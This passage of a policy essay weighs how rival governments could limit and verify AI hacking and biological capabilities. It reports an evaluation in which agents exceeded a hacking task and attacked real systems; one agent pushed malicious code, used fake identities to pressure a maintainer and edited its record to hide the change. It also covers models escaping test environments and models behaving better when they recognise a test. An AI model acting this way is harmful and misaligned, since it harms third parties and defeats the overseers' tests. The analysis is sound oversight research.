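However, it isn't always clear which country is the follower. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said in August that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026)). British and American evaluators had recently found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was far behind the American leaders at hacking. Z.ai's result is its own claim, and the tests differed, so neither government can be sure how much it would lose by accepting a limit on hacking capabilities.

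A limit on propensities would burden the two sides more equally, because neither wants agents that attack other people's computers without orders. But it would give each country less protection from the other, because a perfectly obedient model would still attack a power station if a general told it to. It would mainly protect both countries from accidents, whereas a capability limit could also protect each from a deliberate attack.

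### Finding flaws for attack and defence

Hacking ability is especially hard to limit because defenders need most of it too. To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code, looks for an input the programmers didn't expect, and checks whether the program fails. A defender then repairs the flaw, while an attacker writes code that uses it to break in. The work is the same until that last step, so a ban on models that are good at finding flaws would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

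Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. The flaws reported at its launch included some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Hugging Face had already used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to investigate how agents built with OpenAI models broke into its systems, because the safeguards on leading American models had treated it like an attacker and made the models refuse to help.

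Who gets the model first matters a great deal. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have it repair half the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get it on the same day, they have all 1,000 flaws to choose from, but if defenders have it for three months first, 125 remain. A head start doesn't make the model safe, since an attacker may need only one flaw, but it reduces the danger and still lets defenders use the model.

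Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company also added safeguards against malicious requests. But once the weights are public, Z.ai can't control how people modify the model, and users may be able to remove those safeguards. Rivals may find it easier to agree on who gets access to hacking capabilities, and when, than on a ban.

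A narrower capability limit is more plausible in biology. Vaccine researchers need help with many laboratory methods that a terrorist could also use, but very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. A limit on a few dangerous topics would therefore hinder medicine less than a ban on flaw-finding would hinder computer security. The EU Code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's medical abilities.

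### Why a low score proves little

A capability test shows the least that a model can do. If a model breaks into 30 of 100 test systems, it can break into at least those 30. But it might manage 60 with clearer instructions, more computing time or a tool that the evaluators didn't provide. Drawing out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*.

Even the number of attempts makes a large difference to test results. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of single attempts has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and an 89 per cent chance in ten. Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares what eight developers report about elicitation with what the EU Code requires, mentions chemical and biological test results based on five attempts. For hacking, the success rate over several attempts may be more realistic, because an attacker can often try again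 within seconds, whereas a failed laboratory attempt can waste weeks of work.

The EU Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. This standard is sensible, but what it demands depends on which misusers the evaluators have in mind. A criminal gang might spend a few thousand dollars on improving a model's performance, while an intelligence service could assign 50 engineers to it for a year. The same model might therefore stay below a limit when the gang uses it but exceed that limit when the intelligence service does.

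A lower bound is therefore better evidence that a model exceeds a limit than that it complies. If an inspector gets a model to score 60 when the limit is 50, and others can repeat the result, the model is over the limit. If the inspector gets only 40, somebody more skilled might still get 60. Rivals could make compliance checkable by including the testing effort in the rule, such as "this model scored below 50 with ten attempts per task, these tools and 1,000 hours of computing". An attestation could show that the evaluators had made that effort, but it couldn't rule out that somebody will later find a better method.

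### 153 novices in a laboratory

A high score can also exaggerate the danger, because a person still has to act on the model's advice. Hong and colleagues examined this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use language models from mid-2025 while the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

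The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the task, and it is better evidence about real people than a multiple-choice test. But it can't rule out a substantial effect. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people finished in one group and five in the other. The difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate or greatly reduced it.

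A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow and expensive, and developers might release a better model before the results came out.

The trial also doesn't show how much newer models would help, and a model that gives better advice when an experiment fails could change the result. It doesn't show how much a model would help trained biologists either, who might already know the basic techniques and need advice on only one difficult step. A government that wanted to relax a biological limit could cite the trial as evidence about novices and mid-2025 models, but not about the models under negotiation.

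### Ten runs out of 122

A propensity test has a different weakness. It samples a model's behaviour in situations that evaluators chose, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that evaluators ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

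| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a publicly used open-source program. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

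The evaluators gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. These unusual conditions don't fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

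Agents attacked people in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the rate in ordinary use is different because most users ask for help with a spreadsheet or a letter, and the public versions have their filters on. At 8.2 per cent, a service that handled a million tasks a day would produce about 82,000 such incidents daily. If only one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's challenge and agents never misbehaved on the others, the same service would produce about eight. To estimate the real figure, an evaluator would have to know how often such situations arise as well as how the model behaves in them.

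The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs may therefore include fewer than ten separate decisions to go beyond the task. The test is strong evidence that these models can do this without being told to, but weak evidence of how often they would.

### When a model recognises the test

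Evaluation awareness makes propensity tests harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that a model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at recognising tests over the past year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Anthropic disclosed in its safety analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model suspected it was being tested.

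The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more an evaluation can understate how often it breaks rules. For example, a model might break a rule 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use but only 1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they will measure about 8.1 per cent, which is still a useful warning. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will measure only 1.9 per cent, and a dangerous model could pass.

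Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Awareness of testing can also distort results in the other direction, since an agent that mistakes a real target for part of an exercise might do things it would avoid if it knew people could get hurt. AISI says it can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, so the 19 actions might overstate how willing the models are to harm real people. A mistaken agent can still do just as much damage.

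A ban on evaluation awareness would be hard to write because the EU Code lists it as part of a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. Without some of that ability, an assistant couldn't detect that a user had given it the wrong file. Governments could instead ask for evidence that doesn't depend on a test, such as tamper-evident records of what agents did in ordinary use. A verifier could sample those records like any other data centre work, but someone would still have to judge whether an action was improper.

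### What rivals could check first

The United States and China could begin by requiring tests of whether advanced models can hack or help with chemical or biological weapons. Baker and colleagues give the example of a similar rule, under which developers would measure how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely. A hash and an attestation would be enough to check that the test took place, which is easier than checking that the model is safe.

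The table roughly orders this duty and five other restraints, from those rivals could check soonest to those that need the most research.

| Restraint | Evidence a rival could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test each advanced model before release | Hash of the model and attestation of the test | Whether better elicitation would reveal more |
| Don't publish the weights of a model that fails | Anyone can see that the weights are online | Whether someone shared them privately |
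| Give defenders early access to hacking tools | Access records, with a sample checked by both sides | Whether a defender passed the tool to an army |
| Prevent agents from attacking outside systems | Records from data centres and reports from victims | Attacks that nobody noticed or could trace |
| Don't build models above a capability limit | A repeatable score above the limit proves a breach | A score below it doesn't prove compliance |
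| Don't build models with a dangerous propensity | Tests in many situations and records of ordinary use | How the model behaves in situations nobody sampled |

The rule on publishing weights is unusual because anyone could see its most obvious violation. But detection would come too late to undo the damage, because people could copy the weights within minutes. The rule would deter a company that feared punishment, but it wouldn't stop a spy or a careless employee. Because it would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, Washington might have to offer something in return.

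The rule on agents has the best chance of addressing both American concern about hacking and Chinese concern about control. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, warned on 1 September 2026 about models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. Researchers had reported in August that China's Kimi K3 had bypassed one of AISI's test environments, so both countries have reason to act. The two governments could require developers to keep tamper-evident records and report every attack by an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even before anyone could measure how likely a company's next model was to attack, the governments could check whether the company had kept the records and reported the attacks that victims had noticed.
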